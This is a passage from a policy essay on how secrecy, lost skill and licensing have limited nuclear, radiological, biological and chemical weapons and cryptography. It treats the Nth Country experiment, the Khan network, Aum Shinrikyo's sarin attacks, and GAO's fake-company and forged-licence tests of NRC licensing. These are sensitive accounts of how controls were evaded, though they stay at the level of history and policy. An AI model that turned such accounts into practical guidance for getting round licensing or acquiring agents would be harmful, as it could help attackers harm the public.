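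The need for skill can also disappear. When biologists began using the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy. The skill barrier can therefore fall without anyone leaking a secret, which is one reason people now ask whether AI systems could supply missing skill. Software may have hardly any such barrier because, as Wellerstein pointed out to D'Agostino, the written code of a computer virus is already the finished product.

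### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American officials used the term "Nth country" for whichever state might get nuclear weapons next. The Livermore laboratory in California tested how far such a country could get without access to secrets. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates the test from May 1964 to April 1967.

Livermore asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics, to design a bomb with a "militarily significant" yield. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving records, the physicists could read only open literature but could use Livermore's computers. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that a facial expression might give them a hint.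 They also needed Q clearances, because the law treated any weapon design as classified from the moment they worked it out.

Livermore had expected the work to take one year, but it took nearly three. The physicists chose the more difficult of the two wartime bomb types, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results.

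The physicists thought their design was credible even without a test. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told officials that the experiment had succeeded. Dobson later recalled Frank saying privately that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

Eby and Germain were less confident. Censors have deleted most of their critique, but Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, quotes what remains. The laboratory's calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that there is no clear evidence that the design would have worked as intended. His hunch is that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most. Frank's remark doesn't settle the matter, because "the same order of magnitude"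 could describe a bomb several times weaker than the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and he ranked the participants in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. But they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at wartime Los Alamos had not known, and they could read two decades of published work on explosives and reactors.

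The experiment produced only a design on paper, and nobody made plutonium or machined a part. An appendix to the report gives an estimated cost of about $60 million to build the reactor and processing plants and $10 million a year to run them, with several hundred staff. The experiment suggests that a competent state could work out much of a basic design from a library, but it does not show whether that state could build the bomb.

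How long a secret design delays a state also depends on how long the rest of the bomb project takes. Suppose physicists need three years to produce a design, engineers need seven to produce the material, and both groups start together. Giving the state a finished design on the first day would then save little or no time, because the state would still need seven years to produce the material. Secrets about making the material could cause a longer delay, since they affect the slower part of the work. Dennis counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the real secrets of the Manhattan Project.

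### Whether the world could lose the skill

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in what they called an important but qualified sense, contrary to the common view that they cannot be. After disarmament the physics textbooks would survive, but the designers' skill would be lost when they died unless they had trained successors. Anyone who wanted the bomb back would then have to go through something like the original invention.

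Their evidence comes from history and from interviews with American weapons designers. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American bomb from Fuchs, but took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer, though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. By the 1990s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that the work still needed human judgement. Only a few dozen designers were fully experienced, and according to Dennis it takes about ten years to train one.

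Dennis also gives an example from within the United States. The Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, had access to all the written knowledge at Los Alamos, but its first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device, and observers from Los Alamos recorded the Livermore staff trying to pull the tower down with a jeep.

But these cases have other explanations. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, so the four years it took do not show how long its designers spent learning. Livermore's designers, as Dennis says, were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials, and might have done better with a copy of a proven bomb. The Manhattan Project began with nobody who had built a nuclear weapon and finished in under four years. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might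 build a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did.

Missing skill therefore looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier. Dennis calls it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of skill as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also involves its materials, its institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. This seems more realistic than relying on lost skill alone, since the retirement of designers would matter little if the plutonium and factories remained.

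### Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons. South Africa built six and dismantled them.

Carl Robichaud, who has long funded work on nuclear security, argues in Asterisk that most states weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. Sweden, Canada and Australia were among the first to consider or pursue it. About two dozen countries still keep some of the technology for building one as a hedge.

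Alliances helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to protect allies in Europe and Asia that went without them, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, but exporting countries tightened their rules after India's nuclear test in 1974, and inspectors gained stronger powers after they discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. By then most governments also regarded acquiring the bomb as illegitimate, which Robichaud thinks may have mattered more than any of the rules.

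A state that wants the bomb anyway must obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which Robichaud considers the limiting factor. The plants that make these materials are expensive and hard to hide, so foreign governments can inspect, bomb or sabotage them. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian enrichment equipment in 2010. But force can also strengthen a leader's resolve. Hymans (2012) argues in *Botching the Bomb* that the 1981 raid turned Saddam Hussein's vague intentions into a dedicated weapons programme. Wealth doesn't explain well which states succeed either, since China built the bomb while very poor and oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed.

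Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to bad management. All seven states that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, six failed, Iran's outcome was still undecided, and three succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Hymans argues that the treaty cannot be the main reason because it became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. The later projects were mostly in states whose rulers bullied their scientists and politicised technical decisions.

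Iraq is Hymans's main example. In 1987 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long it would take to get the first machine running. The team head thought it would take two years but was afraid to admit it, so he promised to do it in one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run.

Hymans's figures are unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 16 projects with a known outcome, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about 1% of the time. But the comparison depends on what counts as a dedicated project. Adding Sweden as an early failure, for example, would narrow the gap between early and later projects.

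Critics also doubt that management explains as much as Hymans believes. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam largely left his nuclear scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, and they still achieved little. Iraq also lacked trained staff and industry, and the same regime produced missiles and chemical weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann adds that the Soviet Union and China succeeded despite having the kind of government Hymans expects to fail. Hymans replies that both left their nuclear scientists enough independence, but this makes the type of government a poor guide to how well a project will be run.

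In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on weak state institutions, which left both dictators unable to tell how their programmes were doing. Hymans thinks Iraq's programme had crumbled from within by 1991, but she thinks Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

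Secrecy plays a small part in all these accounts. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that written information rarely explains why a nuclear programme succeeds or fails. Politics, expense, treaties, allies, enemies and saboteurs explain more. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, he doubts that secrecy does much more than "slow things down a little bit", and prefers measures that directly constrain weapons development.

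The best reply is that even a short delay gives diplomacy more time. Wellerstein himself considers this reasonable but hard to prove. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that a treaty, a war or a change of government ends a programme. A two-year delay then gives almost a 10% chance that the state never gets the bomb. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, a delay of a few years decided the outcome in Iraq, but the delay she describes came from a weak state and a disorganised programme. A defender of secrecy would still have to show that withholding documents added to it.

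### Centrifuges and the Khan network

Controls on equipment may also be growing less effective. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and the basic type dates from the 1960s. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 of them acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, arguably within reach of many developing countries today. The machine had changed little while the countries' own industries improved. MIT News adds that Kemp thinks current policies would not have stopped the programmes he studied, so he recommends paying more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

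Kemp finds the technology easy, while Hymans finds that states keep failing at it. Both can be right if a small, competent team can build centrifuges but many governments cannot put such a team together or let it work without interference. In that case, Kemp's evidence shows that ignorance and lack of equipment no longer protect the world very much, and Hymans's shows that incompetence still does. Incompetence is unreliable protection because a government can improve.

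Abdul Qadeer Khan's network is a test case for how far a state can get by buying what it lacks. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to URENCO, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb.

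Khan later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya bought everything he offered, but a 2005 US government report, quoted by Hymans, found that the Libyans could not "put them together and make them work". When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, international inspectors found many of the goods still in their packing crates. Braut-Hegghammer reports that Libyan staff had left some equipment unopened because they feared an unsteady electricity supply would damage it, and that sand blocked the cooling pipes of their Soviet-built research reactor.

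Iran had many more engineers and got more from the network. It began buying centrifuge technology from Khan's associates in 1987 and announced its first enriched uranium in 2006. The purchased designs and parts apparently helped a country able to learn from them, but progress still took almost two decades.

### The attempt to control materials instead of secrets

Some American officials had doubted the value of secrecy before the first bomb existed. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They proposed sharing scientific information, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and letting an international body carry out inspections.

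The most detailed plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the consultants thought inspections alone would be too weak. They wanted a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. States could operate power reactors under licence, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly believed unsuitable for weapons. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

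The consultants wanted to control a chokepoint, the supply of material, so their plan depended much less on keeping governments ignorant than Restricted Data did. A government that knew how to build a bomb would still lack the material, and if it seized a plant, everyone would see the danger.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He gave private industry a larger role in mining and demanded swift punishment of violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union would have to show its only two cards, its uranium reserves and its scientific progress, before the Americans decided whether to continue the game.

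Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Under his plan, the veto would remain and each state would punish violations under its own laws. In December ten members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Observers understood the abstentions as a veto.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Stalin had already committed himself to a bomb and was unwilling to admit foreign inspectors. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until controls were working, which would have left the Soviet Union vulnerable in the meantime. An inspection system open enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets.

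American officials also overestimated how long their monopoly would last. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore, precision industry and enough skilled people, and in 1948 he described the contest as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested a bomb the next year. Groves was right that a bomb takes much more than information, but he underestimated how quickly a determined state could acquire the rest. Confidence that the Soviets lacked the necessary skill made a compromise look unnecessary.

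The IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade after the war. Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The agency inspects nuclear plants but does not own them, and under its basic agreements each state declares which ones it has. Iraq hid a large weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, which suggests that Oppenheimer's group was right to worry about relying on inspection alone.

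### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a private group that had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill large numbers of people. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. By the mid-1990s the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, many more in Russia and, by some estimates, as much as $1 billion in assets. In 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where members looked for uranium.

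Aum tried biological weapons first. Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in biology at Kyoto University, led the work. From 1990 the group made several attempts to spread botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later identified the anthrax as a strain that is harmless to people and used in animal vaccines.

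The chemical programme was more successful. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, made the nerve agent sarin. The sect released it in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13. More than 5,000 people sought medical care after the subway attack, many of them frightened rather than poisoned. Aum had also built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked properly.

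Much of what Aum needed to know was in the scientific literature, and its failures came mostly when members tried to apply it, so secrecy does not seem to have been the decisive obstacle. Analysts disagree about what kind of failure this was. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security, emphasised practical skill. They judged chemical weapons more accessible than biological ones to groups like Aum, and found that Aum had trouble dispersing both.

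Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), puts more weight on organisation. Scientists solve practical problems by sharing what they have learned, and Aum's secrecy and demand for obedience made that difficult. Danzig and colleagues also saw a problem in how Aum was run. Asahara's authority got the programmes money and staff quickly, but he chose managers for their devotion, and they had little reason to report failure. On this account, Aum resembled Iraq under Kamel, and a better-run group with the same scientists might have done more harm.

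Luck mattered too. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near Aum's compound, and the sect destroyed much of its stock. When it learned in March that a police raid was coming, it hurriedly made a new, impure batch and used it on the subway. A purer batch could have killed many more people. Danzig and colleagues compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty. They warned against taking much comfort from Aum's early failures, because the sect had kept trying after each one.

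## Licensing people and materials

Secrecy would have done little to stop Aum Shinrikyo, but a licensing law might have given the police a reason to step in sooner. Japan did not specifically outlaw making or possessing sarin until April 1995, a month after the subway attack.

Licensing is easier to repair than secrecy because a licence controls what people may do or hold, rather than what they may know. Nobody can take back a published secret, but a regulator can withdraw a licence, recover a stolen container or check the next buyer more carefully. Inspectors can also count material and notice when some is missing. But a licence prevents harm only if people without one need the licensed material and cannot get it from somebody who ignores the rules.

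### What each step is meant to catch

Licensing regimes differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. Application: the applicant states who will hold the material, where and why. This puts off people with no plausible use for it, and gives officials claims they can check.
2. Vetting: officials check that the organisation is real and that its staff have no disqualifying record. They are looking for impostors and for people already known to be dangerous.
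3. Conditions: the licence limits the type and amount of material and requires locks, alarms and training. These rules protect against theft from an honest but careless holder, and limit what a dishonest one can collect.
4. Records: the holder logs everything that arrives, leaves or goes to waste. If the seller's records don't match the buyer's, something may have gone missing on the way.
5. Inspection: officials compare the records with what is actually in the building. They may find false entries, or a holder whose standards have slipped since the licence arrived.
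6. Revocation: the regulator withdraws permission from a holder who breaks the rules, and may call the police. The threat also gives other holders a reason to comply.

A weakness at one step can undo good work at another. Careful vetting achieves little if a seller will accept a forged licence.

### Counting nuclear material

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own and run reactors if they obtained a government permit to build the plant and then a licence to operate it. At first the government kept ownership of the enriched uranium and leased it out, but Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. By then much of the underlying science was public, because governments had released it at a conference in Geneva in 1955.

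The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing. The NRC lets most states license ordinary radioactive materials themselves.

Regulators keep track of uranium and plutonium much as an accountant keeps track of stock. At the end of each period, the plant calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

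With perfect measurements and no theft or waste, the difference between a plant's recorded and measured stock of nuclear material would be zero. In practice, some material sticks to pipes or leaves in the waste, and every measurement has some error. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission found that a fuel plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 90 kg of highly enriched uranium. Investigators never agreed on whether the plant had lost it in ordinary processing or someone had diverted it to Israel.

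The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same method to governments through its system of safeguards. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and monitor it between visits with seals and cameras. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, early enough for other governments to respond.

This works well at an ordinary power reactor, where the fuel comes in large assemblies that an inspector can count. It is harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. If such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and more frequent stocktaking reduce the problem but don't remove it.

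Safeguards can also detect violations and still fail to prevent a bomb. North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but in 1992 the agency's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a weapon in 2006. Other governments had plenty of warning from the inspectors but could not agree on an effective response.

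### Undercover tests of American licensing

Radioactive material is much more common than material for nuclear weapons. Hospitals treat cancer with it, and construction companies use it to measure moisture in soil. Since 2001 American officials have worried that terrorists might use it in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The radiation would probably kill few people, but the bomb could force an evacuation and a very expensive clean-up.

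Regulators sort radioactive material into five categories by how dangerous it is to someone close to it. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, category 1 material could kill within an hour. Category 3 material could cause permanent injury after several hours but is unlikely to kill even after days. The strictest security rules apply only to categories 1 and 2.

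The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested the system by posing as a buyer. For *Nuclear Security* (2007), GAO investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper and sent nearly identical applications to the NRC and a state regulator. They found everything they needed for the NRC application on the NRC's website, except for a course in radiation safety.

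An NRC examiner phoned with corrections and asked the company to promise that it would return its machines to its office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators promised anyway. The licence arrived about four weeks after they applied, and nobody had visited. The investigators then altered it to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers offered to sell them more than the NRC had approved. The investigators bought nothing. The state examiner said she would inspect the premises before granting a licence, so the investigators withdrew that application.

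The NRC suspended the licensing programme after GAO described the results, and issued new screening rules within two weeks. In 2008 it dropped what officials called the "good faith presumption" that applicants were honest. Examiners now had to visit every applicant they did not know, using a 14-point checklist. GAO found that by 2013 the NRC also had national systems to track category 1 and 2 sources and check would-be buyers' licences.

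GAO made the next test harder for the examiners. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes how investigators created three fictitious companies and rented real but empty premises for each. They applied for licences for an amount of category 3 material just below the category 2 threshold. Officials visited all three sites and refused two of the licences. They granted the third after an official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining important parts of the business. With that licence, GAO got sellers to commit to supplying enough category 3 material to reach the category 2 threshold in total. The NRC responded with more training, and in 2019 it added questions about security to the site visits.

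In the third test, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), the investigators forged licences instead of applying for them. Two American vendors accepted the forgeries and shipped category 3 material. The investigators refused the deliveries, so the material went straight back. A foreign vendor telephoned the state regulator to check the licence, although no American rule required it to and it could only lose a sale by calling. The regulator recognised the forgery and contacted the FBI.

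These tests are too few, and GAO chose its targets too deliberately, to give a reliable failure rate. They do show that site visits helped, since two of the three companies in the second test failed at that step. They also show that a determined buyer can avoid a stronger step by going through a weaker one.

An applicant may also try more than once, so what officials do after a refusal matters a great deal. Suppose officials wrongly approve one fake company in three. A group that makes three independent applications then has a 70% chance of getting at least one licence. If the first refusal leads to a police investigation that stops the group, its chance is only 33%.

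### How much checking is worth paying for

GAO wants sellers to confirm every category 3 licence with a regulator, and wants the NRC to track category 3 sources nationally. NRC staff drafted a rule in 2022 that would have required the licence checks, but GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that the commissioners split two to two and abandoned it. In June 2026 GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) again urged the NRC to add security features to its licences.

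The two agencies disagree mainly about what counts as harm. The NRC bases its rules on deaths and severe injuries from radiation, which category 3 material would rarely cause. It also considers a dirty bomb unlikely. GAO counts economic damage as well, and cites estimates by Sandia National Laboratories that an attack could cost $24 billion to $30 billion. A 2019 accident at a Seattle research building supports GAO's case. The accident released less than a category 3 amount of radioactive caesium, but it closed the building for about two years and cost $156 million.

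The NRC's staff estimated that the most expensive option for national tracking would cost about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year to run, or $28 million over ten years. If an attack would cost $24 billion, tracking would pay for itself by reducing the chance of an attack in that decade by slightly more than one in a thousand. Nobody knows whether it would do that, since nobody has set off a dirty bomb. But the required reduction is small, and GAO's tests suggest that the checks do have a gap, so on these figures GAO seems to have the better argument.

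The NRC nevertheless plans to relax some of its rules for the more dangerous categories. In *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), it proposed dropping the weekly checks that category 2 material is still in place. It would also stop requiring employers to reinvestigate trusted staff every ten years, because no reinvestigation since 2013 had led an employer to withdraw anyone's access. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists March 2027 as the date for the final rule.

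Dangerous insiders are rare, so even a good check could easily find none in 13 years. A check that has never found one may well be useless, and employers must already remove people as soon as they learn of a problem, but GAO has found that companies struggle to judge which employees they can trust with such material.

### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American laboratory worker with white supremacist connections, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection, which sent them. Having the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had ordered them.

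Congress responded in 1996 by telling health officials to list dangerous pathogens and toxins and control their transfer between laboratories. After someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, two further laws tightened the rules, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts. These laws barred certain people from access to the listed agents and required laboratories to register even to possess them.

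To register, an institution lists the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the rooms they will use and the work they plan to do. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate. The FBI searches electronic records on each person for disqualifying facts, such as being in the country unlawfully, and repeats the search every three years. Laboratories need permission for each transfer and must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

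The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. During the year it carried out 196 inspections and revoked no registrations. Laboratories reported nine losses, no thefts and 273 releases, a term that includes any exposure of a worker. None of the releases made anyone ill.

The programme granted 4,210 approvals in 2024 and refused access to 18 people, so the FBI's check excluded about 0.4%. The low rate could mean that dangerous people seldom apply, perhaps because they expect the check. But a records search can't detect a risk that nobody has recorded, and the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a government scientist who already had approved access.

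Licensing also covers a smaller share of the possible sources than it does for plutonium, because many of the listed agents occur in nature. In 2024, laboratories notified the programme 1,484 times that they had identified a listed agent, often in a sample from a sick person or animal. An outsider may therefore not have to rob or deceive a registered laboratory to get an agent, although a natural source does not make a weapon easy to produce, as Aum's harmless anthrax showed.

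Officials must review the list every two years, so it is easier to correct than Restricted Data, which stays secret until someone acts. In a December 2024 rule, the agriculture department's inspection service removed five agents (APHIS, 2024). Three were species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, and laboratories had registered these three with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention more often than any other agents. Many laboratories had thus spent about two decades following strict rules for bacteria that officials eventually decided did not need them.

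### What the pathogen rules cost research

The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that such rules might hinder work on vaccines and treatments, leaving people more vulnerable. *Pathogen Security* discusses this concern, and Beatrice Dias and colleagues tested it in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

They counted American research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, and compared those counts with the research funding awarded. They also used author lists to see who worked with whom and how long people stayed in the field. For some comparisons they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover.

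The field produced more papers after 2002, and Discover's *Study* notes that the laws did not seem to deter new scientists. But authors left the field faster than authors who studied *Klebsiella* left theirs, and some international collaborations on anthrax shrank. The largest change was in cost. Before 2002 scientists published 17 anthrax papers for every $1 million of funding, and afterwards only three, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. CMU Portugal, a research partnership involving the study authors' university, put the overall rise in the cost of research on these agents at two- to fivefold.

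The laws probably explain only part of this. Congress greatly increased funding for biodefence at the same time, and much of the money went to new laboratories and equipment, which produce no papers for years. Large new budgets also tend to pay for less productive projects. If funding rises tenfold and the number of papers doubles, each paper costs five times as much, even without any new rules. The *Klebsiella* comparison can't separate the effect of the laws from that of the funding, because that field had no similar increase in funding. The number of papers is also a crude measure of the research's value, since one good vaccine may matter more than a hundred papers.

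The study makes it hard to argue that the rules placed little burden on scientists. They had to spend time on background checks, inventories and paperwork, and some left. But the study doesn't show whether the rules were worthwhile, because nobody has measured how much misuse they prevented.

### A measured case: methamphetamine

Attacks with pathogens or radioactive material are too rare for anyone to measure whether licensing reduces them. Illegal drug use is common enough for such measurements, and governments try to limit it partly by controlling precursors, the chemicals used to make the drugs. Most precursors have legal uses, so governments usually regulate suppliers and shut down those who sell to illegal producers.

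In mid-1995 the US government closed two companies that had apparently supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's illegal methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the months before and after, mainly with records from California. Their results show both a very large effect and a quick recovery:

| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
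| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

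Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property crime or violent crime.

There is good evidence that the closures caused these changes. The government acted suddenly, and several independent sets of records soon changed in the expected direction. Arrests alone would be weak evidence, because they also depend on what the police choose to do, but the police do not decide how many people go to hospital. California had an unusually large methamphetamine problem, so the effect may have been different elsewhere.

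The recovery happened because other companies made similar chemicals and high prices gave traffickers a strong incentive to find them. Later controls have had mixed results. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, studied state laws that restricted sales of cold medicines containing precursors. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but the study found no sign that people used less of the drug. Large producers, many of them in Mexico, did not depend on American pharmacies.

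### When one success is enough

A temporary effect is still worth having when the harm happens every day. If hospital admissions immediately fell by half, then rose steadily back to normal over 18 months, the closures prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions.

The same pattern is much less reassuring for a single catastrophic attack. Suppose terrorists would succeed on average once every 20 years. The chance of at least one attack in the next 20 years is 63%. A control that halves the risk for 18 months and then stops working lowers that chance only to 62%. If the control halved the risk for all 20 years, the chance would fall to 39%.

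A short interruption can do more than this if people use the time well. Police may arrest the group while it looks for another supplier, researchers may finish a vaccine, or the group may give up. Methamphetamine producers had customers and steady profits drawing them back, whereas a small sect planning one attack might not find a new source so easily. But an attacker might need only one delivery, while a drug producer needs a constant supply.

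How long the interruption lasts depends largely on how many other sources exist. Methamphetamine traffickers had many. Few plants can separate plutonium or enrich uranium, and inspectors watch most of them, so a group that loses one source of weapon material has little chance of finding another. Dangerous pathogens are harder to control in this way than plutonium, because closing a laboratory does not remove bacteria from soil and livestock.

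## The attempt to control cryptography

Cryptography, the practice of writing messages so that outsiders cannot read them, is even harder to control than pathogens because it requires no dangerous material. Anyone with a computer and a correct description of a method can use it. It is therefore a severe test of the premise that outsiders cannot get restricted knowledge elsewhere.

Governments wanted to restrict encryption because it hides the messages of hostile states and criminals from intelligence agencies and the police. But it also protects bank transfers, medical records and private letters, so most people who want it have lawful reasons.

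### What public-key cryptography does

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, such as a list of settings for a cipher machine. Armies had to print, deliver and guard enormous numbers of these keys. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret in advance. The recipient makes two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

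This works because some calculations are easy to do and very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but if it has only the product, finding the primes may take longer than anyone can wait. With very small numbers, one method goes like this:

1. The recipient chooses the primes 5 and 7 and publishes their product, 35.
2. The sender wants to send the number 8. He raises 8 to the 35th power, divides the result by 35 and sends the remainder, 22.
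3. The recipient raises 22 to the 11th power and divides by 35. The remainder is 8, the original message.

The recipient used the primes 5 and 7 to find the number 11, since 35 × 11 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1). An eavesdropper sees only 35 and 22. He could easily factor 35, but not a product hundreds of digits long.

*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes this method in only about a page. A good programmer could soon turn that page into a working program, whereas a bomb designer with a correct page of physics would still have years of work ahead.

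### The secret British discovery

Clifford Cocks worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and his note was secret. He was answering a question from his colleague James Ellis. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone had thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret. He changed his mind when he read a 1944 Bell Telephone report. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line to drown out the speech for an eavesdropper. The recipient could subtract the noise because he knew what he had added.

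Ellis concluded that secrecy was possible without a shared key if the recipient took part in the encryption. One night in bed, he worked out that this could also apply to ordinary encrypted messages. He proved it in a January 1970 report, using imaginary tables of numbers that were far too large for anyone to build.

According to *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008), GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle to non-secret encryption but could not think of a way to do it. Several studies over the next three years produced nothing useful. Cocks found a method in November 1973. Two months later, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described another, in which the two parties pass a message between them three times.

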